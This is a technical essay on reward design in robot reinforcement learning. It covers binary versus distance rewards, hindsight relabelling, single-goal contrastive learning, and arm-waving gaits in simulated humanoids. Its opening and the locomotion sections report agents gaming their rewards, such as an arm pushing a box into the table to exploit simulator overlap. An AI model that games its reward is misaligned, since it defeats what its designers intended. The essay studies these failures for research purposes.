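With the binary reward, the arm also learned to exploit the simulator, which allows objects to sink slightly into each other. In the pushing task, it pressed the box into the table so that the contact forces pushed the box out onto the target. The researchers added a penalty for the depth of the overlap, so the final reward for pushing was not strictly binary.

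They then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, with a second network that estimated the box's position from camera images. The robot succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact positions and failed when the estimates were slightly wrong. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations, the robot succeeded in 5 of 5. Ten trials are very few, and even if the retraining had made no difference, there would have been a one in twelve chance of all three failures falling in the first five.

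### Why the distance rewards failed

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with rewards of the form

r = λ‖x − g‖ᵖ − ‖x′ − g‖ᵖ

where x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the action and g is the target. They tried λ = 0 and λ = 1, and p = 1 and p = 2. With λ = 0 the reward is minus the distance or its square, and with λ = 1 it is the reduction in that quantity. None of the four versions solved any task, with hindsight or without it. Clipping large distances, rescaling the rewards and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object did not help either.

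They offer two explanations. One is that the reward and the test of success measure different things. For example, under the squared-distance reward, which did best of the four, an arm that always leaves the box 8 centimetres from the target never succeeds but receives −64 for the final position. An arm that puts the box exactly on the target nine times out of ten and misses by 30 centimetres the tenth time receives a lower score, −90 on average.

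The other explanation is that these rewards penalize wrong moves, which discourages exploration. Suppose the box is 20 centimetres from the target and a beginner's clumsy push moves it 5 centimetres in a random direction. Leaving the box alone earns −400 per step. After the push, the average is −425, because pushes in the wrong direction lose more reward than pushes in the right direction gain. (Plain distance gives the same result by a smaller margin.) An arm that can't yet control the box does best by not touching it, and some of the arms learned to leave it alone. Under the binary reward, the arm earns −1 whether or not it makes the push. Standing still was a local optimum for the underpowered car in the first section for a similar reason.

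This experiment doesn't test potential-based shaping, which the theorem of Ng and colleagues shows to be harmless to the best policy, because the distance rewards replaced the goal reward. The version with λ = 1 looks like shaping, but it lacks the factor γ. Write d and d′ for the distance, or its square, before and after the action. With γ = 0.98,

d − d′ = (d − 0.98d′) − 0.02d′

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, with −d as the potential. The remaining term is the λ = 0 reward divided by 50. The theorem therefore implies that λ = 0 and λ = 1 have the same best policies, so the four formulas amount to two objectives, distance and squared distance, neither of which contains a separate reward for success.

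### Adding guidance without removing the goal

Later work that kept the success reward and added guidance has had better results. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, ran an experiment close to the missing test. They kept a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise, and added potential-based shaping. A network trained on demonstrations assigned a high potential to states and actions that resembled them. On simulated pick-and-place and peg insertion, a successor to DDPG never found the goal without shaping. With shaping, it learned both tasks in at least four runs out of five. However, the unshaped learner did not use hindsight, and a potential learned from demonstrations contains far more information than a distance. Because this potential also depends on the action, the agent has to add it back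 to its value estimates when choosing actions, or the best policy may change.

*Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting* (2024) more directly compares adding a dense reward to a success reward with replacing the success reward entirely. On a simulated task of sorting objects into bins, the two rewards together did best, the success reward alone came second, and the dense reward alone came last.

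The size of the added reward matters as well. For a gripper that searches for objects buried in grains, *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) uses

20 × [1/(d′ + 0.1) − 1/(d + 0.1)] + 800 if the gripper retrieves the object

where d and d′ are the distances between gripper and object before and after the step. Over an episode without discounting, the first part adds up to less than 200 however the gripper moves, because the term 1/(d + 0.1) can't exceed 10. Hovering over the object is therefore worth far less than lifting it.

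Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu (2020), in *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*, added distance penalties to the binary reward and kept hindsight. Training on pick-and-place converged after about 400 epochs (fixed blocks of training), compared with 650 for the binary reward alone. They describe one trained model for each reward, so chance may explain part of the difference. Their penalties depended on the gripper's distance from the target, so a bad push of the box added no extra penalty. When they penalized each direction separately, penalties ten times too large kept the arm from moving vertically, and it explored less. *D-Shape* (2022) also combines shaping with hindsight, but it recomputes a potential-based reward for every substituted goal.

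### How later comparisons came out

Plappert and colleagues, from the same group at OpenAI, repeated the comparison in 2018 on four tasks for the arm and four for a simulated robot hand. They ran DDPG with and without hindsight on both binary and dense rewards, using five seeds for each combination. Hindsight with the binary reward did best. But hindsight with the dense reward also learned the arm tasks, so the dense reward's complete failure in 2017 must have depended partly on details of that experiment. Without hindsight, DDPG usually did better with the dense reward, and on the hand tasks it often learned nothing with either reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations* (2019) also found that hindsight did worse with a dense reward.

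Plappert and colleagues suggest that the binary reward makes the return easier to estimate, because the network only has to distinguish success from failure. A dense reward for the hand depends on distances and on differences between rotations, which are complicated functions to learn. The dense reward also favours turning an object directly towards its target, when it may be better to get a proper grip first. OpenAI released dense versions of all eight tasks, but its *Ingredients for robotics research* recommends the binary ones as more realistic for robotics.

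A binary reward can also produce better final behaviour without hindsight. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-jointed arm to bring its fingertip to a target. One reward was the negative of the fingertip's distance from the target, with 1 for each step inside the target. Another was −1 per step until the fingertip arrived and almost stopped, which ended the episode. In 30 runs of each, agents with the distance reward learned faster, but after training, agents with the −1 reward reached a large target about three times as fast and a small one about twice as fast. The difference was marginal on two physical arms.

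Vasan and colleagues tried another two-valued reward, 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, in episodes of fixed length. Those agents also did worse than the ones that received −1 per step, so the advantage did not come simply from having two reward values. Ending the episode on arrival and requiring the arm to stop may both have contributed.

They also found an easy way to predict whether such a reward would work. They let the untrained policy move at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it hit the goal, treating ten hits as enough. Four physical robots that met this standard then learned from camera images with one to four and a half hours of experience each. The count depended on the time limit for each attempt. One arm averaged about 13 hits with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds but about 8 with a limit of 30 seconds, probably because it got stuck in unhelpful positions during long attempts.

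### Demonstrations as an alternative

If random movement almost never produces a grasp, a person can demonstrate one. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) added 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality to DDPG with hindsight. Training pulled the policy towards a demonstrated action wherever the agent estimated that action to be better than the policy's choice. The arm learned pushing four times as fast as with hindsight alone, and sliding twice as fast. It also learned pick-and-place without starting any episodes with the box in its grip, which hindsight alone never managed. Only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations hit the target, but relabelling turned the misses into usable successes.

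Nair and colleagues then tested block stacking. With a reward only for the finished stack, their method stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, while hindsight alone never succeeded. With four blocks, their method's success rate fell to 1%. Starting some episodes partway through a demonstration raised it to 54%. Rewarding each correctly placed block instead raised it to 91%.

When Nair and colleagues rewarded the agent for each block but removed the pull towards the demonstrated actions, it placed one more block and stopped. Stopping early was a local optimum because continuing could have knocked over blocks that were already earning reward. Researchers still use the arm and hand tasks with binary rewards to test learning from a few demonstrations, as in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025).

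### Eight arms in one workspace

*RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) used hindsight to plan the movements of up to eight robot arms that share a workspace. The arms must bring their tools to up to 40 positions among obstacles, and any arm can take any task in any order. Each completed task earns an equal share of a total reward of 1, so each of 40 tasks is worth 0.025. The controller also receives a penalty for every command that would cause a collision.

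After a failed episode, the algorithm stores an imaginary one in which it has moved some of the tasks to points on the paths the arms took. This suits reaching better than pushing, because a moving arm always passes through some positions, whereas a box may never move. Lai and colleagues found that a shaped reward could do about as well as hindsight, but it had to be tuned well. They used hindsight because it was simpler.

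The controller learned to complete 95% of tasks after 6 to 24 hours of training, and its paths kept improving for another two to six days. Adding a collision penalty still reduced collisions and shortened the work, although in theory it is unnecessary because collisions waste time and discounting already reduces the reward for finishing late. For demonstrations on physical arms, Lai and colleagues also added a weak penalty for acceleration to discourage unnecessary movement, which a reward for completed tasks penalizes only if it causes delay.

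### What can count as a goal

Hindsight assumes that any state the agent reaches can serve as a goal, instead of relying on the designer to know how to make progress. The designer supplies a rule m(s) that gives, for every state s, a goal that s satisfies. For the box, m(s) is the box's position. The designer must also be able to recompute the reward for the new goal, and changing the goal must not change how the world responds to actions. The assumption fails where only one outcome counts, as in chess, where redefining winning doesn't turn a lost game into an example of how to win.

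Hindsight also depends on the goals an agent happens to reach being useful for learning to reach the goals it will be given. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a maze where the goals lay far from the start. Hindsight learned to reach them in only one of five runs, because what the agents learned about nearby positions didn't carry over to the distant goals. A distance reward failed in every run and drew the agents into a corridor at the top of the maze. More generally, Roldan Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning and reusing primitive behaviours to improve Hindsight Experience Replay sample efficiency* that hindsight improves learning from past attempts but doesn't guide exploration, so training takes a very long time.

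Relabelling can also mislead the agent when an action's outcome is random. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. With 100 possible states, the action reaches any particular goal 1% of the time. In the relabelled records it always reaches the goal, because the algorithm chose the goal afterwards, so the agent overrates the action. They had not seen this cause problems in practice.

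Hindsight relabelling helps even when the agent has only one goal. When Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the arm the same target in every episode, it learned much better with relabelling than without. It learned faster when the targets varied, so the researchers advise training on several goals even when only one matters.

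## A robot arm shown one goal and given no other guidance

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in a bin. The arm aimed for that same goal in every attempt, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the goal. The arm received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals, but it still learned to move its hand, push the block and pick it up before it first completed the task.

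### A binary reward in another form

The agent's objective is to maximise its chance of being in the goal state s*, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s*)

With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal at step 50 and stays there scores 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If it arrives at step 100, it scores about 0.37. When the states are discrete, this is the same objective as a binary reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere, because the expected reward at step t is P(sₜ = s*). The factor 1 − γ only changes the scale.

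A robot arm moves continuously and never reaches exactly the goal state, so Liu and colleagues replace the probability of reaching it with a probability density. The designer then doesn't have to choose a tolerance for how close is close enough. They did use a tolerance to count successes, but the agent never received the result and so didn't learn from it, as it would from an ordinary binary reward.

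### Learning from attempts that all fail

The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a critic to recognise which states tend to follow which actions. The critic has two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s,a), and the other turns a possible later state into another list of 64 numbers, ψ(s′). The critic's score is the dot product φ(s,a)·ψ(s′), which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results.

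To train the critic, the algorithm picks a moment from a past attempt and the state that came a random number of steps later. It mixes this state with later states from other moments and adjusts both networks so that the state that actually followed scores highest. Every recording shows which state followed, so the critic can learn even from a failed attempt.

With enough data, the score approaches

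log [(how often s′ follows this action) / (how often s′ occurs overall)]

Suppose one block position makes up 1% of all later states, but 4% of those that follow a push to the right and 0.5% of those that follow a push to the left. The push to the right scores log 4 = 1.39, and the push to the left scores log 0.5 = −0.69. If that position is the goal, the policy learns to push right.

The algorithm trains the policy on many goals, which it draws from states in past attempts, much as in hindsight relabelling. But whenever the arm collects new data, it aims for the one hard goal.

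Liu and colleagues expected this to work badly. Until the arm has reached the goal, the critic has no examples of it, so its scores for the goal should be meaningless. Apart from a little randomness in the actions, the algorithm contains nothing meant to encourage exploration.

### Four tasks that random movement never solved

In three separate tasks, the arm had to put a lid on a box, a block in a bin and a peg in a hole. In a fourth task, a point had to travel through a spiral maze. Liu and colleagues trained agents from five random seeds on each task and, for comparison, ran a policy that moved at random. On each arm task, the random policy failed for 75 million steps.

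| Task | Random attempts, all failures | Attempts before first success (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Block in bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The first successes were probably not luck. If random movement put the peg in the hole once in 200,000 attempts, it would have only a 5% chance of failing 600,000 times in a row. Even at that rate, random movement would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding within 15,895 attempts. It also produces far fewer hits in these tasks than Vasan and colleagues looked for before they trusted a binary reward.

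The cleanest comparison changed only the goals the agent aimed for while collecting data. In one version, a person supplied a range of goals from easy to hard, and the agent aimed for a random one in each attempt. Agents that always aimed for the hard goal instead succeeded considerably more often on all four tasks.

The other comparisons also changed the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues trained SAC, the algorithm from the first section, with a dense reward written for each task, with a binary reward, and with a binary reward plus hindsight. They also tried RIS, which trains a second policy to propose subgoals halfway to the goal. These agents rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze. SAC's total reward rose during training with the dense reward, so it was learning something. These results don't show that giving an agent only a goal works better in general than giving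 it a dense reward, since earlier researchers had solved the arm tasks with dense rewards.

Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar ranking, though with lower success rates, in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*. Single-goal contrastive learning succeeded in 43% of attempts at inserting a peg and 27% at picking up and placing an object. SAC and another standard algorithm, PPO, had success rates of zero on both tasks with a binary reward. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) report that groups of agents trained with the same approach learned to coordinate in tasks where other methods with the same sparse feedback never succeeded.

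### Punching the lid and flicking the block

Liu and colleagues saved copies of the agent throughout training and watched what each one did. In all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. Some of what it did had no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over, pushing the block far away and knocking the peg against the box. Liu and colleagues compare this to play.

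The researchers measured exploration by dividing the workspace into a grid and counting how many different cells the object had visited. The count levelled off for the lid and the peg once the agent succeeded reliably, but kept rising until near the end of training for the block, where success came later. Nobody had programmed this levelling off, whereas designers who add noise to an agent's actions often have to schedule the noise's decline.

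Agents with different random seeds learned different ways to move the block. One pushed it against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. Another gripped it, lifted it and dropped it gently. A third used either method, depending on how close the block was to the wall. A reward for grasping would probably have kept the agents from learning to flick the block.

The trained agents could also recover from mistakes, for example by picking up a peg they had dropped. Liu and colleagues tested them by shifting the object by up to 5 centimetres in each direction, either at the start or partway through an attempt. In three of four tests, these agents did better than the ones trained on a range of goals.

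### Whether the early movement is random

Only the first 10,000 steps, about 80 attempts, were random by design. After that the arm followed its policy, and the order in which the skills appeared suggests its movements were not entirely random. Liu and colleagues could not explain why, but they ruled out one explanation and found an important clue.

Specialising in a single goal does not explain why the policy does well. It did worse when the researchers trained it on the hard goal alone instead of on many goals from past attempts. The form of the critic seems to matter for exploration. When they replaced its two lists of numbers with a single network that took in the state, action and goal together, the agent no longer explored well.

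Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, a group that includes two of the original authors, proposed a mechanism. Suppose training makes φ(s,a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. Then, for a goal g,

φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) × expected sum of γᵗ ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g)

The right-hand side is a discounted return, so the policy behaves as if the agent received a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g) in each state s, which is the critic's measure of how similar s is to the goal. The agent effectively has a dense reward even though no one designed one.

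If this reward never changed, the agent could get stuck in a place that merely looked like the goal. But the critic keeps changing it. In the version that Bastankhah and colleagues analyse, every list has length 1, and at the start all the lists are alike. Each therefore consists of a shared part, c times ψ(g), and a part of its own. The score for moment i and later state j is

c² + (own part of i)·(own part of j)

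The term c² is the same for every pair, so it doesn't help the critic pick out the true future, and it limits how much higher a true future can score than an unrelated one. If c is 0.8, the shared part takes up 0.64 of the squared length, which leaves a difference of at most 0.36. If c is 0, the difference can be as large as 1. Training therefore shrinks c, and the states the agent has visited lose their similarity to the goal. Unvisited states keep theirs, so the agent goes there next, much as the maze robot of Matignon and colleagues did with optimistic starting estimates. When the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes one of the true futures, and the states on the way there become more similar to it, so the agent keeps to that route.

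Bastankhah and colleagues tested the idea by editing the critic's lists. In a maze of four rooms, they gave a patch of floor the same list as the goal, and the agent often detoured to the patch on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite list, the agent avoided that room and found another route. These experiments are strong evidence that similarity to the goal steers the agent, at least in mazes. For the arm, the evidence is only observational. In the bin task, the hand moved towards regions that the critic rated as similar to the goal, then moved on after their similarity fell.

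The mechanism doesn't depend on neural networks. One version stored a list of 16 numbers for each state in a table and was given the effect of every action. It explored well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. When Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience, probably because a separate score for the goal changes only after the agent has reached the goal, whereas the lists change with every attempt. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses contrastive learning to reward agents for reaching states with unpredictable futures, and its method also depends on two separate lists.

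The mechanism may also explain why easier goals didn't help. When the agent in the four-room maze aimed for a new random goal in each attempt, the places it had visited kept some of their similarity to the real goal, and it often got trapped in small areas. Those goals were random lists of numbers, so this is only indirect evidence about sensible steps chosen by a person.

When its goal was unreachable, the table-based agent explored the whole maze until every state had a similarity of zero, and then moved at random. By contrast, the neural-network agent Liu and colleagues had studied headed towards an impossible goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. Bastankhah and colleagues have no guarantee of how quickly the method finds a goal, and in the worst case the table-based version has to search every state.

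### Deeper networks

Liu and colleagues used networks with only two hidden layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with far more layers. Their agents aimed for many goals, so the results concern contrastive learning in general rather than the single-goal version. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time agents spent near the goal by 2 to 5 in arm tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 in some simulated humanoid tasks.

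Performance often jumped at a particular network depth, and the humanoid's behaviour changed too. With 4 layers it fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there upright. With 256 layers it learned to vault over a wall that blocked its way in a maze. The lunging was therefore the best policy the 4-layer network learned, rather than exploration that would fade with practice.

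A small network can also learn the mistake built into a hand-designed distance reward, which scores a robot hand highly for being near its goal even when a barrier is in the way. In a maze where the agent had to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall between them. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the shape of the maze.

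Wang and colleagues also separated the benefit of better exploration from that of better learning. They trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, so a deeper network could not make up for poor exploration.

However, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) found in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* that even very deep contrastive agents struggle to reach distant goals. Their alternative, which maximises the time an agent stays at its goal, did 2 to 8 times as well on long locomotion tasks and about equally well on arm tasks.

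### Contact and tall towers

Shen and colleagues trace many of the failures in handling objects to the moment of contact. Until the gripper touches a block, nothing the arm does affects the block. The critic trains on pairs of moments and later states, and most of these show the block lying still or moving by itself. Few show how the arm changed the block's course. They made the critic train more often on later states in which the gripper was about as far from the object as it is at contact. Success at picking and placing rose from 27% to 57%, while peg insertion hardly changed. A real robot that had trained in simulation to play air hockey hit 12 of 20 targets, compared with 5 without the change. The designer has to supply the contact distance, so the method reintroduces a little guidance.

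Long tasks are the other main difficulty. In *BuilderBench*, Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025) built a simulator with more than 50 block structures for agents to assemble. Their agents, trained from scratch, solved none of the non-trivial ones. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) used the simulator to study tower building. Agents trained with plain contrastive learning could stack two cubes but fell behind on taller towers. With their own method, agents learned to build towers of up to eight cubes, or five with a gripper, without any rewards. Agents rewarded for novelty never succeeded on the eight-cube task in a billion steps.

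Park and colleagues achieved this by bringing back subgoals, which the agent works out itself from the critic's lists. It places intermediate points between the list for its current state and the list for the goal, and aims for the farthest point it seems able to reach. It also chooses how many points to use, and needs fewer as the tower nears completion. With a fixed number, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower. In two mazes where the only goal was at the farthest location, the method did better than plain contrastive learning, while hindsight relabelling and RIS never succeeded.

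## Simulated runners that wave their arms

The single-goal arm punched a lid and flicked a block without any reward from a designer. A dense reward can also produce strange movement, which may last after training. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated humanoid at DeepMind mainly for running forward. Bellegarda and Byl, in *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the humanoid flails its arms in the accompanying video, and they call this a probable local optimum. The video shows trained agents, so the flailing isn't early trial and error.

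### A reward for forward speed

The humanoid has 28 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and its motors directly control 21 of them. At each step it receives

r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second, w is the sideways speed, and y is the distance from the centre of the track. The term ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques, or turning forces, of all the motors. The reward for speed stops growing at a cutoff, usually 4 metres per second. The final 0.02 is a bonus for each step without a fall.

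A humanoid running at 3 metres per second down the centre of the track receives a reward of 2.975 per step before the torque penalty. Being a metre off course reduces the reward by 0.05. The bonus for staying up is tiny, but a fall ends the episode, so the runner also loses the speed reward from the remaining steps. No term is specific to the arms, which affect the reward only through the torque penalty and their effect on speed, direction and balance.

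Heess and colleagues found the humanoid much harder to train than their other two bodies, a quadruped and a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane. The humanoid tended to exploit gaps in the reward or get stuck in local optima, which led to "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". The gaits varied widely with the random seed, even under otherwise identical settings.

Some of these differences came with slower learning or a lower final reward, which suggests local optima. Others did not affect the reward. Better exploration might help an agent that is stuck in a local optimum, but if an odd gait earns as much as a normal one, the reward gives the agent no incentive to change. For every terrain, Heess and colleagues also obtained several agents that ran well and looked good, so the reward did not require an odd gait.

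### Hurdles that grow taller

Heess and colleagues kept the reward simple to test whether agents in a varied environment could learn skills that designers usually build into the reward. Every episode had a new course, with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps, hills and walls. The agents learned to jump over gaps and run around walls, although the reward had no term for either.

The courses also served as a curriculum, because their obstacles varied in difficulty. In front of a hurdle that is too tall, a reward for forward speed works much like a sparse reward, since a slightly higher jump that still fails gains almost nothing. The agent has to clear some hurdles by chance before it can learn to jump. Heess and colleagues trained the two-legged walker on two kinds of course, one where the hurdles grew taller along the track and one where low and high hurdles came in random order. The walker trained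 on gradually taller hurdles improved faster on both easy and hard test courses. They show results for one representative walker per kind of course, and did not repeat the comparison with the humanoid.

They also hoped that varied terrain would discourage peculiar solutions, since a gait that works only on flat ground would fail on rough ground. Walkers and quadrupeds trained on hurdles did cope better with some changes, such as different friction, slopes or weaker motors. Varied terrain probably does less to discourage arm-waving, because an arm in the air usually hits nothing, whereas a badly placed leg hits the hurdle and makes the runner fall.

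### What it costs to wave an arm

The torque penalty should discourage useless movement, but it is small. If each motor's torque is measured as a fraction of its maximum, a humanoid that swings its arms by running two shoulder motors at full force adds 2 to ‖u‖². This lowers its reward by 0.04 per step, a little over 1% of what it receives at 3 metres per second. Waving for 1,000 steps reduces the total reward by 40, while falling 100 steps before the end of the episode reduces it by about 300. Training adjusts the policy according to noisy totals like these, so it can easily take a long time to detect that the waving is a waste.

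Now suppose the waving helps a little. At full force it adds 0.06 metres per second, and at lower force it adds proportionally less. The table shows how much waving changes the reward per step for different weights on the torque penalty. (It leaves out the small penalty on squared speed, which would take back about 3% of the gain.)

| Torque penalty weight | Full force | Half force | Quarter force |
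|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.060 | +0.030 | +0.015 |
| 0.02 (the actual weight) | +0.020 | +0.020 | +0.013 |
| 0.03 | 0 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
| 0.06 | −0.060 | 0 | +0.008 |
| 0.12 | −0.180 | −0.030 | 0 |

Waving at full force stops increasing the total reward once the penalty weight reaches 0.03. Waving at half force gives half the extra speed for a quarter of the penalty, so it still increases the reward until the weight reaches 0.06. A squared penalty therefore makes the waving smaller but never quite removes it. The weight also applies to the legs, so raising it sixfold to reduce the waving may produce a runner that is slower or stands still.

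The example assumes the humanoid is below the cutoff speed of 4 metres per second. At or above that speed, going faster adds no reward, and even gentle waving reduces the reward unless it helps with balance.

### Habits from early training

An agent can also keep using a movement that is worse than the alternatives because it learned that one first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane. It was rewarded for forward speed and learned to travel on its back.

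Irpan's "best guess" is that the agent found through early random movement that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so it began to fall forward consistently. It then found that a burst of force turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. Once it was flipping every time, it always landed on its back, and from there pushing itself along was easier to learn than getting up and running. Each change increased the reward, but together they led the agent away from the gait Irpan wanted. Heess and colleagues prevented this habit in some runs by ending the episode whenever the humanoid's head came within 1.1 metres of the ground.

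Bellegarda and Byl had a similar problem with Robosimian, a four-limbed robot that they trained in simulation to skate on passive wheels. The reward was forward speed, with no penalty for effort. When the policy controlled the 28 joints directly, the robot typically sank close to the ground and skated on three limbs while waving a rear limb in the air. They then let the policy choose where each skate should go and used standard geometry to work out the joint angles. With the reward unchanged, the robot scored far higher in a tenth of the training steps.

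Robosimian's waving was probably a local optimum, since this result shows that its body was capable of better skating. The result also shows that a designer can sometimes remove a trained habit without changing the reward. However, the new controls were designed using a lot of human knowledge. They held each skate at a fixed height and let it move only 10 centimetres to either side, which ruled out waving a limb in the air.

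### Commands that are already at the limit

Irpan's other example is a simulated arm with two segments that must reach a target with its tip. The reward was based on the tip's distance from the target, with a small penalty for effort. In one run the arm spun very fast. Irpan attributes this to the network's initial random weights, which produced very large positive or negative outputs, so the motors ran at full force from the start.

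Outputs beyond the limit, which engineers call saturated, make exploration harder. Suppose the simulator limits every command to between −1 and 1. If the network outputs 0.5 and the noise is up to 0.3 either way, the agent tries commands from 0.2 to 0.8 and can compare the results. If the network outputs 5, the same noise gives values from 4.7 to 5.3, and the simulator turns them all into 1. The agent repeats the same command each time, so it can't learn that less force would be better.

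The arm also has momentum, so one gentler command hardly slows a fast spin, and the agent would have to choose several in a row to bring the tip under control. The underpowered car in the first section needed sustained pushes in one direction for the same reason.

### Why full force can be the best choice

So far, full force has been an accident of how training began. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, show that it can also be optimal. In many mechanical systems, the effect of a motor is proportional to its force. The best action a at any moment, from −1 to 1, is then the one that maximises

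k·a − c(a)

where k is how much a small push adds to future reward and c(a) is the charge for force. With no charge, the expression is a straight line in a, so its highest point lies at one end. The best action is 1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative, however small k is. The table gives the best action for three ways of charging, with a weight of 0.1 chosen for illustration.

| Value of a push, k | No charge | Charge of 0.1 × \|a\| | Charge of 0.1 × a² |
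|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An arm that barely affects a runner's speed has a k close to zero. Without a penalty on force, the best policy still swings the arm at full force, unless k is exactly zero, in which case every action is equally good. With a penalty proportional to force, the best policy keeps the motor off until a push adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, then runs it at full force. A penalty proportional to the square of the force produces graded movement.

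Seyde and colleagues found the predicted pattern in trained agents. On several standard simulated tasks, policies that could choose any force mostly chose the extremes. Agents limited to the two extremes generally did about as well, with four learning algorithms. The researchers then had new agents imitate the trained ones, to separate the final behaviour from the exploration that led to it. Imitators limited to the extremes did well on every task except the one with a humanoid. The reward for that task penalises force, as does the reward Heess and colleagues used, so the tendency towards extremes probably explains less of the flailing than it would without a penalty.

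Penalizing force can keep agents from finding rare rewards. Seyde and colleagues tested this with sparse rewards and a force penalty in three tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, walking on two legs and running on four. Agents that could choose gentle actions learned to use less force and never found the reward. Agents limited to full force solved the tasks, because the penalty was the same for every action and so didn't favor one over another. In a version of the quadruped task with dense rewards, penalties on force and on abrupt changes made movement smoother, but the quadruped scored lower on the original reward.

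### Penalties on energy and abrupt commands

Researchers who train humanoid robots now use many more terms than Heess and colleagues did. Motors that jump between extremes can damage a real robot, so two of the usual terms penalize abrupt commands. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RuN*, use both in a controller for walking and running:

0.04 (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² + 0.06 (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)²

for each joint. The first term charges for any change in the command and the second for a change in its rate of change. A command that flips between −1 and 1 at every step costs 0.16 + 0.96 = 1.12 per step, more than half the maximum reward for moving at the right speed, which is 2. A command that swings smoothly between the same limits once every 50 steps costs only about 0.0003. These penalties are therefore very effective against jitter, but slow, sweeping arm movements are almost free.

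Energy penalties should catch the slow movements. In practice, according to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, designers often set them so low that they do little to reduce excessive torque, because higher weights can interfere with walking. It is also hard to know in advance what a given weight will do. *ECO* replaces the weight with an energy budget. Training maximises

reward − λ (energy used − budget)

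and raises λ whenever the robot exceeds the budget. The designer then chooses a limit on energy, and training finds the penalty needed to meet it. On a child-sized humanoid, this used about 2.3 times less energy than ordinary training with energy penalties. The robot's arms stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a budget would stop arm waving.

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a complete reward for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. The table lists the reward's 14 terms and adds the assumption about good movement behind each one.

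| Term | Weight | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed and direction | +1.0 | The right speed is the one the operator asks for, and faster is no better |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | +1.0 | The robot should turn only on command |
| Not having fallen | +0.15 | Staying up has value in itself |
| Rocking of the trunk, squared | −0.05 | A steady trunk is better |
| Tilt of the trunk, squared | −1.0 | The trunk should be upright, even at speed |
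| Joint speeds, squared | −0.001 | Slow joints are better than fast ones |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 | Movement should be smooth |
| Change in commands, squared | −0.05 | Each command should resemble the last |
| Joints beyond their limits | −5.0 | The robot should stay within its normal range of motion |
| Mechanical power of the joints | −0.00002 | Effort is a cost, whether a motor drives or brakes |
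| Arms away from their default pose | −0.1 | The arms have a proper place |
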